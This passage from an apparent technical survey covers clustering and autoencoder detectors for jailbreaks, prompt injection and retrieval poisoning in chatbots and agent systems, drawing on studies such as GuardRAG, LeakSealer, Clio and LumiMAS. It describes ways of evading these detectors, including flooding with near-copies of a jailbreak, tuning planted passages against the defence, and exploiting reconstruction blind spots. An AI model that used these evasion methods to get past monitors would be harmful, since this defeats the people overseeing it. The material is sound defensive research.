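The distance rule and the small-cluster rule catch different items. If twenty customers paste in tables of call charges, k-means may give the tables a centre of their own. Each table then lies close to a centre and gets a low distance score, but the small-cluster rule flags all twenty. A single pasted table is more likely to end up on the edge of a large cluster, where only the distance rule can flag it. K-means has to assign every item to a cluster. Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) rejected it for grouping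 chatbot conversations in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, partly because it often forced conversations into ill-fitting clusters.

### Choosing k and scaling the distance

The lowest achievable sum of squares falls as k grows and reaches zero when every item has its own centre, so it cannot determine k by itself. A common alternative is the silhouette score. For each item, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 when the item is much closer to its own cluster than to any other and negative when it is closer to another cluster. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tried a range of k on embeddings of harmful chatbot responses, used the silhouette score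 to choose one, and then ran k-means again inside each cluster to find subgroups.

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) calls it unrealistic to expect a builder to know the number of clusters in advance. Its method forms initial clusters with k-means, then uses a language model to merge those that belong together.

The value of k that gives the tidiest clusters may not be the best one for detection. If k is too small, centres fall between real groups, so ordinary messages get high scores and attacks in the gaps get low ones. If k is too large, a handful of attacks hidden in the reference data can get their own centre, and later copies of them will score close to zero. To choose k, one can set aside some harmless messages, fit k-means with several values of k, and compare the distances from those messages to their nearest centres. As k increases, the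 distances fall quickly while k-means is separating real groups, then level off. The value where they level off is a reasonable choice, provided someone reads a few messages from each of the smallest clusters before accepting those clusters as ordinary.

Raw distance also ignores how much a cluster's members vary. Questions about a bill's due date may be nearly identical, while questions about home networks differ a lot. Suppose the spread, meaning the typical distance of a member from the centre, is 1 for the billing cluster and 3 for the network cluster. If one message is 3.5 units from the billing centre and another is 3.5 units from the network centre, dividing by the spread gives scores of 3.5 and 1.17. With a threshold of 3, the detector flags only the first message.

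The detector should use the cluster with the smallest scaled distance, which is not always the one with the nearest centre. It also needs a minimum spread, because a cluster of near-identical automated messages has a spread close to zero, and changing one word could then produce an enormous score.

Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), uses the covariance matrix Σ to extend this scaling to every direction. A Gaussian mixture combines several Gaussian distributions, each with a weight πᵢ, and scores an item by −log ∑ᵢ πᵢ N(x; μᵢ, Σᵢ), which is high when the item is improbable under the mixture as a whole.

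FREQMASK-KM, the clustering detector by Chen and colleagues, adds its own refinement by selecting features separately for each cluster.

### DBSCAN

DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) groups items by finding crowded regions instead of centres. It does not need the number of clusters in advance, and the clusters can have any shape. It labels items outside every cluster as "noise", and a detector can use that label directly as a flag.

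The builder chooses a radius ε and a minimum number of neighbours, MinPts. Every item then falls into one of these categories:

- A core point has at least MinPts items within ε, usually counting itself.
- A border point has fewer, but lies within ε of a core point.
- A noise point is neither.

Suppose five items lie on a line at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.9 and 6.0, with ε = 1 and MinPts = 3. The items at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 each have at least three items within ε, counting themselves, so they are core points. The item at 2.9 has only itself and the item at 2.0 within ε, but the item at 2.0 is a core point, so the item at 2.9 is a border point. The item at 6.0 is noise.

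DBSCAN can visit the items in any order. If it starts at 2.9, it provisionally labels that item noise because it is not a core point. It then visits 1.0, which is a core point, so it starts a cluster and adds the neighbours at 1.5 and 2.0. Because 2.0 is also a core point, its neighbours join the cluster too, including 2.9, which loses its noise label. The cluster has no more core points to expand from, so DBSCAN moves on to 6.0 and labels it noise. The order does not affect which items are noise in the end, but it can affect which cluster a border point joins if the point is within reach of two.

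The usual way to choose ε is with a k-distance plot. The builder computes each item's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k equal to MinPts (or one less if MinPts counts the item itself), and plots the distances from smallest to largest. The curve typically rises slowly for items in crowded regions and then sharply for isolated items. The distance at the bend is the candidate for ε.

The plot also shows the maximum number of messages that can be flagged. Suppose there are 10,000 messages and the bend comes after the 9,700th, at a distance of 0.4. With ε = 0.4, 9,700 messages are core points, so at most 300 can be noise, and fewer if some of them are border points. If the curve has no clear bend, choosing ε largely means choosing how many messages to flag.

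Huang and colleagues had to tune both DBSCAN settings to get good results on their drilling data, whereas isolation forest worked without such tuning. Their data had labelled anomalies, and a builder without labelled attacks cannot tune for detection in the same way.

### HDBSCAN and uneven density

A single radius, ε, rarely suits all traffic. If ε is small enough to separate two dense groups of billing questions, DBSCAN may label all the more varied questions about home networks as noise. Raising ε enough to keep the network questions together may merge the billing groups with each other and with anything nearby.

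HDBSCAN, a hierarchical version of DBSCAN, avoids choosing one radius. It first replaces the ordinary distance d(a, b) with the mutual reachability distance, which Bhandarkar and colleagues give as

d_mreach(a, b) = max{d(a, b), core_k(a), core_k(b)},

where core_k(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. In a crowded region, core_k is small, so most distances stay the same. An isolated item has a large core_k, which pushes it away from everything else.

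Suppose an odd message lies between a billing group and a router group, 0.3 from the nearest member of each. With ordinary distances, it could join the groups at a radius of 0.3. With the adjusted distances, both links become 0.5 if the message's k-th nearest neighbour is 0.5 away. The members of each group connect at much smaller distances, so both groups form well before the message can join them.

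HDBSCAN then connects all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and removes the links from longest to shortest. This breaks large clusters into smaller ones, much as if DBSCAN had run at every radius. HDBSCAN keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities. It can therefore handle uneven density, keeping both a loose network cluster that exists at a large radius and a tight billing cluster that exists at a small one.

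The builder still has to set a minimum cluster size. A group of 60 questions in Welsh can form its own cluster if the minimum is 20, but with a minimum of 100 the questions become noise or part of a larger cluster.

HDBSCAN can label many prompts as noise, or outliers. Bhandarkar and colleagues ran it on English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with many models, and set the minimum cluster size well above the default to get broad topics. HDBSCAN found 29 topics and labelled about 24,000 prompts as outliers. They attributed these outliers to the variety of the prompts' wording and subjects, and left them out of their topic analysis. A detector that flagged every outlier would have sent all of these prompts to a reviewer.

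Many such items may not be unusual. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, used HDBSCAN to group excerpts from research papers about the limitations of language models. They found that many outliers "were not true noise" but close in meaning to existing clusters, and reassigned outliers by distance. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) also reassigned HDBSCAN's outliers to the nearest cluster, by running k-means from the centres HDBSCAN had found.

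Reassigning outliers to clusters makes sense when the aim is to sort texts by topic. In a detector, reassigning them all would remove every flag, including the correct ones. A builder can instead rank the outliers by their distance to the nearest cluster, so that reviewers see the most isolated messages first.

### Scoring a new message

K-means can score a new message immediately by measuring its distance to each centre, because the centres stay fixed. DBSCAN and HDBSCAN label only the messages in the batch they are run on, so one that arrives later has no label.

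For DBSCAN, the simplest solution is to store the core points and measure the new message's distance to the nearest one. If the distance is at most ε, the message would have joined that point's cluster; otherwise, the detector treats it as noise. The distance can also serve as an anomaly score, so the builder can choose a threshold other than ε. Common HDBSCAN software has a similar approximate method, which finds where a new item would fall in the existing hierarchy without changing it.

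Another option is to run the clustering again with the new messages included. This keeps the clusters up to date, but a message's label can then change because of other people's messages. A third option is to train a classifier on the labels from the old batch and use it to label new messages without clustering.

### When the attack is the crowd

Suppose the support chatbot receives 5,000 messages in a week, and the builder runs DBSCAN on them with ε = 0.3 and MinPts = 10. Fifty are copies of one jailbreak with a few words changed, sent from different accounts. Their embeddings lie within 0.05 of one another. Each copy has at least fifty messages within ε, counting itself, so all fifty are core points and none is labeled noise. A customer also asks whether the router will work on a canal boat. The nearest message is 0.45 away, so DBSCAN labels the question noise.

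If that question is the only noise point, the detector has flagged one harmless message and missed every attack, so its detection rate and precision are both zero. A single copy of the jailbreak, far from all other messages, would have been flagged as noise, so the attacker escaped detection by sending more copies.

With a cut-off of 2%, the small-cluster rule could catch the fifty copies, which are 1% of the traffic, but it would also flag messages from sixty customers reporting the same power cut. Removing near-duplicates before clustering would leave one copy of the jailbreak, which DBSCAN would label noise, but reworded versions could remain and form a cluster. Scoring the messages against clusters from earlier, clean traffic would flag all fifty copies, but it would probably still flag the question about the canal boat.

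Real attacks can form dense clusters too. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that retrieve documents and give them to a language model as evidence for its answer. In the experiments, an attacker planted several passages that supported the same wrong answer. The study examined 900 cases across three attacks and three sets of questions. In 896 of them, the planted passages were on average closer to one another than to the harmless ones. In 862, all the retrieved planted passages fell into a single cluster.

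GuardRAG therefore looks for groups of similar documents instead of outliers. It retrieves ten documents for each question, drops near-duplicates, and groups the rest with hierarchical agglomerative clustering. This method starts with each document in its own group and merges the closest groups until the distance between them exceeds a threshold. Among clusters of at least three documents, GuardRAG removes the one that scores highest on a combination of relevance to the question, size and compactness.

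One method for removing planted passages sets a separate distance threshold for each question. Much like reading a k-distance plot, it sorts the documents' distances to their nearest neighbours and places the threshold in the middle of the largest gap. In one example, the five planted passages all had a neighbour within 0.37, while the next document's nearest neighbour was 0.61 away, so the threshold was 0.49. A cap prevents unusually large thresholds. On MS MARCO, a set of questions with documents from the web, a fixed threshold of 0.4 removed 18% of planted passages. A fixed threshold of 0.6 removed 83% of them, along with 24% of harmless documents. The adjustable threshold removed 95% of planted passages and 10% of harmless documents.

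Jiao and colleagues also tried DBSCAN in place of hierarchical clustering, with a minimum of three neighbours. On MS MARCO, this version wrongly removed 48% of harmless documents, compared with 10% for the original. This is probably because DBSCAN joins items through chains of neighbours, so a harmless document close to one planted passage can end up in the same cluster as all the planted passages. The 48% comes from removing a dense cluster from about ten documents, so it does not predict how often DBSCAN would label a harmless chatbot message as noise. Still, the choice of clustering algorithm can change the number of false alarms several times over.

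Flagging groups of similar items causes false alarms when harmless items are also similar. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to clean results, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of harmless documents, and answer accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. An attacker can also make the planted passages less similar to each other. When an attacker used feedback from the defence to do this, GuardRAG removed 72% of planted passages, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without any defence.

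### LeakSealer: clusters with human labels

If neither isolation nor crowding reliably indicates an attack, a person can inspect each cluster and decide whether it contains attacks. *LeakSealer* (Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues, 2025) presents a system based on this idea. The system uses labels, so its results don't show that detection works without examples of attacks.

LeakSealer takes a history of conversations and computes one embedding of 1,024 numbers for each question-and-answer pair. PCA reduces each embedding to 50 numbers, and UMAP reduces those to 10. HDBSCAN then groups the conversations and selects typical members of each cluster, called exemplars. A language model suggests keywords for the exemplars and outliers, and a person marks each exemplar and outlier as safe or unsafe. The other members of a cluster get the label that most of its exemplars have. Each outlier counts as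 its own cluster, so the person has to judge every outlier.

The final step is to train a conventional classifier on these labels so that it can classify new conversations. It uses the 50 numbers from PCA, because Panebianco and colleagues consider UMAP unsuitable for conversations outside the original batch. When traffic changes, the operator can run HDBSCAN on recent conversations and have someone label the new exemplars and outliers.

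Panebianco and colleagues tested LeakSealer on three datasets. ToxicChat has 10,166 exchanges from a public chatbot demo, with labels for toxic content and jailbreaks. OpenAI's moderation dataset has 1,680 labelled texts. The third dataset, which they made, has 1,048 exchanges with a chatbot that could leak personal information from invented documents. In all the tests, the datasets' labels replaced a human reviewer's judgements, so the results assume a reviewer who always agrees with the labels.

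On ToxicChat, LeakSealer spread the labels from exemplars to the rest of each cluster with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.75. About 8% of the exchanges are unsafe. In 1,000 exchanges, LeakSealer would catch about 60 of 80 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 16 of 920 safe ones, a false positive rate of about 1.7%.

The paper also reports a purity of 0.97 on ToxicChat, which sounds more impressive than it is. Purity is

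P = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ |Cₖ ∩ Tⱼ|,

where N is the number of items, Cₖ is a cluster and Tⱼ is a class, here safe or unsafe. It is the share of items that belong to the majority class of their cluster. Because about 92% of ToxicChat is safe, putting everything into one big cluster would already score about 0.92. Purity also rises when clusters get smaller, and a cluster of one is always pure. Precision and recall are more informative here.

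For new conversations, Panebianco and colleagues trained the classifier on a random 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The table compares its precision and recall with those of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta.

| Dataset | LeakSealer, past conversations | LeakSealer, new conversations | Llama Guard 3, new conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
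| OpenAI moderation | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Personal information | 0.68 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.31 |

LeakSealer did much better than Llama Guard on two datasets and slightly worse on the third. But the comparison favours LeakSealer, because its classifier learned from labelled examples from the same dataset, while Llama Guard used general training and instructions. A random split can also put near-copies of one prompt in both the training and test data. This is a real possibility in ToxicChat, where one cluster contains 882 exchanges with the keywords "bathroom, mixer, faucet, minimalist, design".

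That cluster comes from an example report on ToxicChat's test portion, which shows how much work the reviewer would have. HDBSCAN put 4,690 exchanges into 22 clusters and left 393 outliers, nearly 8% of the total. The outliers included prompts about sloth comics and winter forests as well as unsafe content, so outlier status alone would have been a poor way to flag unsafe exchanges. Some questionable requests formed clusters instead, including a group of 41 with the keywords "murder, crime, logic, puzzle, riddle".

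The largest cluster had 2,048 exchanges, about 40% of the total. Its keywords included a person's name, "details" and "information", and Panebianco and colleagues interpret it as attempts to obtain information about individuals. If about 8% of all the exchanges they clustered are labelled unsafe, as in the whole dataset, at least four-fifths of this cluster must be labelled safe. Either the keywords are misleading or the dataset's labels, which concern toxic content, do not cover this kind of request. Either way, a reviewer should read several members of a large cluster before labelling all of it.

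### Clio: reading clusters for misuse

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses clustering on a much larger scale. Its Clio system groups conversations so that staff can look for patterns, including misuse they had not anticipated (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude first summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done. Clio then embeds the summaries and groups them with k-means. Claude writes a title and description for each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that staff can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

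The abuse that Clio revealed was often in large clusters. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. An anomaly score for individual conversations could easily miss both, because each conversation had many others like it. Similarity across accounts revealed the abuse. A builder can look for this similarity by recording how many accounts contribute to each cluster and how quickly the cluster grows.

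Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse. In research on general usage, Clio also deletes clusters with too few conversations or accounts, to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, gives the example of a cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. Anthropic turns this deletion off for safety investigations. Anyone who copies the research version to look for attacks would delete the small clusters that may contain them.

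Clustering can also help find mistakes in other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71. Where they disagreed, staff found groups of false alarms, including requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. They also found misses, such as a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes in which the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations. The comparison treated Claude's ratings as correct, so any errors they share with the classifiers would go unnoticed.

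Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's clustering on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it put 94% in the right broad category. The test measures sorting by topic, which is easier to check than whether a cluster is harmful. Anthropic takes no automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone, and authorised staff review suspicious clusters first.

Clio is still in use under the name Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Three outside research groups used it in 2026 to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. When such studies find clusters of conversations that break Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated data to its safeguards team.

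Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that cluster descriptions can overstate harm. Claude is instructed to favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". A cluster's title also tends to reflect its most worrying members. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor, so Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

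The guidance also says that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Claude may describe the same behaviour in different words, which can split one topic across several clusters, and a small cluster may combine unrelated activities. The variation between runs is a serious problem for the small-cluster rule, because a conversation could be in a cluster of 40 in one run and 4,000 in the next. A builder can measure this by repeating the whole process, including any summarisation, several times and counting how many flagged conversations stay flagged.

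## Flagging by reconstruction error: autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses a message and then tries to rebuild it. If it was trained only on ordinary traffic, it should rebuild unfamiliar messages badly, so the size of the error can serve as an anomaly score. It doesn't compare the message with groups of earlier ones, so the builder doesn't have to choose a number of clusters or a radius. It can also score a new message as soon as it arrives.

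### From message to score

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder g turns the input x, such as an embedding of 384 numbers, into a much shorter list z = g(x), of perhaps 32 numbers. The layer that holds this short list is the bottleneck. The decoder f then turns z back into a list of the original length. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average squared error over the M reference examples, which Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, writes as

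L = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − f(g(xᵢ))‖².

After training, the anomaly score of a new message is its own squared error, s(x) = ‖x − f(g(x))‖², also called the reconstruction error.

The network cannot preserve all the information in 384 numbers when it compresses them to 32, so it has to rely on patterns in the reference data. If two features always rise and fall together in ordinary messages, one number can represent both. When a message breaks that pattern, the network reconstructs it inaccurately and the message gets a high score.

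Michelucci demonstrates this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After training on 60,000 digits, an autoencoder with a 64-number bottleneck scored 10,000 new digits and one picture of a shoe. The shoe had the largest error, 0.062. The second largest, 0.022, was for a badly drawn digit that could have been a 4 or an unfinished 9. Like the Welsh question, this digit was unusual but harmless.

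The sparse autoencoder (SAE) described earlier turns its input into a much longer list of features, according to the definition in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026). It limits information by keeping only a few of those features active, whereas an ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers. An SAE usually supplies features to a separate detector, while an ordinary autoencoder is itself the detector.

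### How wide, and for how long

With only 8 numbers in the bottleneck, Michelucci's autoencoder rebuilt a 4 as a 9. With 16, most digits were recognisable, and with 64 they were clearer. If a text detector's bottleneck is too narrow, it will rebuild ordinary messages badly and their scores will overlap with those of attacks, but if it is too wide, the network may copy all its input, including attacks.

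According to *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders* (2026), builders usually choose the bottleneck width by following a convention, by training networks of several widths and comparing them, or by letting the width adapt during training. Without labelled attacks, they can only compare how well each network rebuilds harmless messages, and wider networks generally do this better. A reasonable choice is the width at which the improvement levels off, as when choosing k for k-means.

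Too much width may be less harmful than the theory suggests. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, treated photographs of objects as normal and pictures of house numbers as anomalies. Their best autoencoder without a bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.696 for the best one with a bottleneck. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tried 426 autoencoder configurations on 44 sensor readings from a water-treatment test plant. The one they chose had layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so even the narrowest layer was wider than the input. They chose it using labelled attacks, which a builder may not have.

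Training proceeds in passes through the reference data, called epochs, and usually stops when the error on held-out harmless examples no longer falls. Ozbek and colleagues allowed up to 100 epochs but stopped after 15 without improvement. Stopping early prevents the network from memorising individual reference messages, which would raise the scores of new harmless ones. It doesn't guarantee good detection, because the held-out examples contain no attacks.

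Two autoencoders with similar errors on harmless data can also flag different items. Michelucci recommends training several and using either the average or the highest of their scores. Using the highest score will catch more attacks but raise more false alarms, unless the builder sets a new threshold for it.

### Attacks hidden in the reference data

An autoencoder learns to rebuild whatever its reference data contain, including attacks. Ozbek and colleagues measured how this affects detection by adding randomly chosen attack readings to the normal training data. When the added attacks equalled 10% of the normal data, the autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.867 to 0.566. A version that takes sequences as input fell from 0.881 to 0.440 with only 1% added.

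PCA, which also scores items by reconstruction error, started lower, at 0.813, but never lost more than 0.045 in any test. It keeps only a few linear directions, and a small number of attacks probably hardly moves them. Nearest neighbours fell from 0.848 to 0.335 with 1% contamination, so autoencoders are not the only detectors that need clean data. All these detectors used thresholds set on clean, labelled data, so contamination could do more harm in practice.

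*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) reports a similar test of a related model on seven small datasets. Its mean AUROC was 0.833 with clean training data, 0.751 when 5% of the data were anomalies, and 0.720 at 20%. Most of the drop occurred by 5%, so removing half of the attacks from a log may recover little of the lost performance.

One way to clean the data is to track how well an autoencoder reconstructs each item early in training. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, train an autoencoder for just ten iterations and, after each one, measure the cosine similarity between every item and its reconstruction. This similarity tends to change in unusual ways for anomalies, so they use an isolation forest to find the items whose similarity fluctuates abnormally,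 then delete them. This raised F1 by an average of 11.2% across eight detectors and ten datasets of network traffic, card payments, heart recordings and images.

The method kept at least 90% of the normal items, but it worked poorly when anomalies were numerous and deleted some items even when the data contained no anomalies. On the support chatbot's logs, it could well delete the few questions in Welsh, which would make later Welsh questions look even stranger. A builder should therefore read a sample of what it deletes.

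### Variational and sequence versions

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number in the bottleneck, and the decoder works from a random draw. The usual training loss has two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)).

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and q(z | x) is the distribution that the encoder produces. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far that distribution is from a standard normal distribution, and β sets its weight. This term makes nearby points in the bottleneck decode to similar outputs. A builder can also include it in the anomaly score, which then rises when a message has an unusual position in the bottleneck.

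The drawback of a VAE is its blurrier reconstruction, which can reverse the scores. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, trained a VAE on sharp photographs and tested whether it flagged blurred ones. The VAE reconstructed the blurred photographs more accurately because they contained less fine detail. Its average AUROC over seven blur tests was 0.133, so a blurred photograph usually scored as more normal than a sharp one. Very simple inputs could cause the same problem in other kinds of data, and scoring a few of them is an easy way to check.

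The encoder in a long short-term memory (LSTM) autoencoder reads a sequence in order, carrying information forward from each step to the next. The decoder rebuilds the whole sequence from the compressed version. The autoencoder can therefore flag ordinary steps in an unusual order, such as an agent sending a payment before it looks up the invoice. Ozbek and colleagues scored windows of 30 consecutive readings and counted a window as an attack if it contained any attack reading. A flag on a window doesn't show which reading was abnormal, although the builder can look for the step with the largest error.

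### The extreme point that passes

An autoencoder can rebuild an input perfectly even if nothing like it was in the reference data. For example, suppose the data have two features, the bottleneck holds one number, and all the reference data lie on the diagonal between (−2, −2) and (2, 2), centred at zero. A linear autoencoder can store the average, z = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and decode it as (z, z), which rebuilds every reference item without error.

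| New point | Bottleneck z | Reconstruction | Squared error | Distance from centre |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.4 |
| (10, 10) | 10 | (10, 10) | 0 | 14.1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 1.4 |

With a threshold of 1, the detector flags (1, −1) but passes (10, 10), even though (10, 10) is five times further out than any reference item. The network has learned that the two features are equal, but not how large they normally get.

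Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this problem is general. PCA keeps d directions, the columns of a matrix V, and rebuilds x as xVVᵀ. Take any point a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers. Because the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, VᵀV is the identity matrix, so

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

PCA reconstructs points along the directions it keeps with zero error, even when they are arbitrarily far from the data, so reconstruction error can't flag them. A fully trained linear autoencoder keeps the same directions and misses the same points.

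Most autoencoders are non-linear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Far enough from the data in a given direction, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and the blind spot can return. The blind spot may not extend forever, because the encoder and decoder may not match exactly at that distance. Sigmoid units make distant points harder to reconstruct because their output levels off for large inputs.

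Bouman and Heskes tested this on small two-feature datasets, using autoencoders with a one-number bottleneck. ReLU autoencoders trained on a single cluster or a curved band reconstructed some points well outside the data almost perfectly. For the single cluster, the error at those points was lower than in much of the region the data occupied. With two clusters, the error was also low in part of the gap between them. A sigmoid autoencoder did well on one cluster, but with two, its error in a band between them was lower than for many normal points.

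They then trained an image autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck on the digits 4, 5 and 7. To look for unusual images that it rebuilt well, they decoded points from across the bottleneck and measured the network's error in rebuilding the resulting images. One image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. With an autoencoder trained on 0 and 1, they found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for real ones. No threshold could flag either image without also flagging every training digit.

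These failures appeared in only some networks, depending on the digits and the random starting point, and sometimes a blind spot vanished in one epoch and reappeared in the next. A builder without labelled anomalies cannot assume that a network is sound because it has performed well so far. Some generalisation is also useful. For example, one low-error area contained an unusually slanted 1, which a detector ought to accept.

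### What this means for text

Bouman and Heskes' proof for linear networks applies to any list of numbers, including embeddings and activations, though they did not test text. Anomalies in run statistics are especially easy to miss because these statistics have no natural upper limit. If duration, steps and tokens normally rise together, an agent stuck in a loop may raise all three in the usual proportions, and the run may still have a low reconstruction error.

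Many embeddings are scaled to length 1, so no point can be arbitrarily far from the others, but there are still gaps between groups. A message whose embedding lies between billing questions and router questions could get a low reconstruction error even if no customer has ever written anything like it.

The failure is probably harder to exploit in text than in the image experiments. Any grid of pixels is an image, so whatever the decoder produces from a blind spot can be used as an input. A point in embedding space may not correspond to any message, and an attacker would need to find wording that lands there and still works as a jailbreak. But an attacker can try thousands of wordings, and the experiments don't rule out accidental misses. The failure need not ruin average performance, since autoencoders did about as well as nearest neighbours in Xiao and Fan's tests on text embeddings.

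### Do the usual fixes work?

Narrowing the bottleneck can't fix the diagonal example, which already has the narrowest one possible. Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal data and the other digits as anomalies. Widening the bottleneck from two numbers to nine raised AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893. They argue that a network with too little capacity keeps what the normal groups have in common but loses what is specific to each, which causes false alarms. A network with too much freedom also rebuilds combinations of the groups that never occur, which causes misses.

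Regularisation adds a penalty or a harder task to training so that the network cannot learn to rebuild everything. For example, a denoising autoencoder receives a disturbed item and must produce the original. Yamaç and colleagues found that this alone helped only marginally. Their method also penalises the network if its output stays too close to the disturbed item. With the nine-number bottleneck, their method raised AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897.

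The larger gain came from adding a second autoencoder that rebuilds the hidden layer of the first. With the same training method, this raised AUROC to 0.909, and adding a sparsity penalty and hiding parts of the input raised it to 0.929. On 16 harder tests with degraded photographs, average AUROC rose from 0.504 for a plain autoencoder to 0.941.

Yamaç and colleagues can guarantee their method only near the disturbances sampled in training, but it also worked on some others. Training included no rain or underwater effects, yet the version with two autoencoders detected photographs with these effects with average AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.985. For text, the builder has to decide what to disturb and how. If the disturbance turns a billing question into something close to a billing question in Welsh, the network will learn to give harmless Welsh questions high scores.

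The most direct way to handle the diagonal example is to score the hidden layer. The reference items have z between −2 and 2, so z = 10 is clearly abnormal. The point (1, −1) has a normal z of 0 but a high reconstruction error, so a detector that checks both scores catches both points. Yamaç and colleagues saw the same pattern in their digits. Of an 8 and a 1, the image error exposed only the 8, and the hidden-layer error exposed only the 1.

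Bouman and Heskes are sceptical of relying on distance or density in the hidden layer. The encoder can map very different inputs to the same place, so an anomaly may land among normal items. Their blend of 0 and 1 lay where the two digits meet in the bottleneck, so a distance check there might well have missed it too. They recommend searching a trained network for blind spots, using an optimisation method if the bottleneck is too large to search point by point. A simpler safeguard is to also measure the distance to the nearest reference examples in the original space. If that distance alone catches as many anomalies, the autoencoder is unnecessary.

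### LumiMAS: three autoencoders for teams of agents

*LumiMAS*, presented at the AAMAS 2026 conference, applies these ideas to systems in which several LLM agents work together. It trains a separate set of three autoencoders for each application:

- The first is an LSTM autoencoder for run statistics. Each agent's turn supplies 35 numbers, including its duration, token counts, tool failures and repeated actions.
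- The second is an LSTM autoencoder for text. It reads the sequence of embeddings, 384 numbers each, of what the agents' language models write.
- The third is a linear autoencoder that joins the compressed outputs of the other two and tries to rebuild them.

The researchers built seven applications on two software platforms. Two were versions of a trip planner, and the others wrote stories or Instagram posts, analysed home inspection reports, or were designed to provoke hallucinations (made-up answers) or biased answers. The researchers collected more than 2,000 harmless runs of each application. The test set for each type of failure had 200 runs, half of them failures.

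The researchers trained only on harmless runs, but they chose the threshold with the best F1 on another 200 labelled runs, half of which were failures. Someone building a detector without labelled failures would have to set the threshold another way and could get worse results.

The table gives the share of failures detected, followed by the share of harmless runs flagged, in five applications whose agents ran on GPT-4o mini. All figures are averages over five training runs. The direct injection figures are also averaged over three attacks on the trip planner: one planted false information, one forced badly formatted output that wasted time and tokens, and one installed a hidden trigger.

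| Failure | Run statistics | Text | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination | 64% / 13% | 63% / 20% | 65% / 12% |
| Bias | 63% / 46% | 67% / 44% | 65% / 33% |
| Direct prompt injection | 83% / 40% | 87% / 23% | 84% / 24% |
| Prompt injection through web pages | 97% / 9% | 91% / 9% | 94% / 6% |
| Poisoned document database | 80% / 75% | 71% / 28% | 61% / 65% |

The web-page attack was the easiest to detect because it made agents follow one deceptive link after another, which was visible in the run statistics. The poisoned database changed what the agents wrote but not how they worked. On that attack, the statistics detector flagged three-quarters of harmless runs, and the combined detector flagged harmless runs more often than poisoned ones.

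LumiMAS presents the combined detector as the most stable choice, but the text detector was slightly better on average. With the three direct injections counted separately, the text detector caught 79% of failures with a false positive rate (FPR) of 25%, while the combined detector caught 77% with an FPR of 27%. On the second trip planner, adding run statistics raised the FPR from 9% with the text detector to 38% with the combined detector.

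How the features are joined also matters. Feeding statistics and text into one autoencoder from the start raised detection of the poisoned database from 61% to 82% and lowered its FPR from 65% to 38%. But it raised the FPR for hallucinations from 12% to 33%. A builder needs some examples of the failures in question to choose between these designs.

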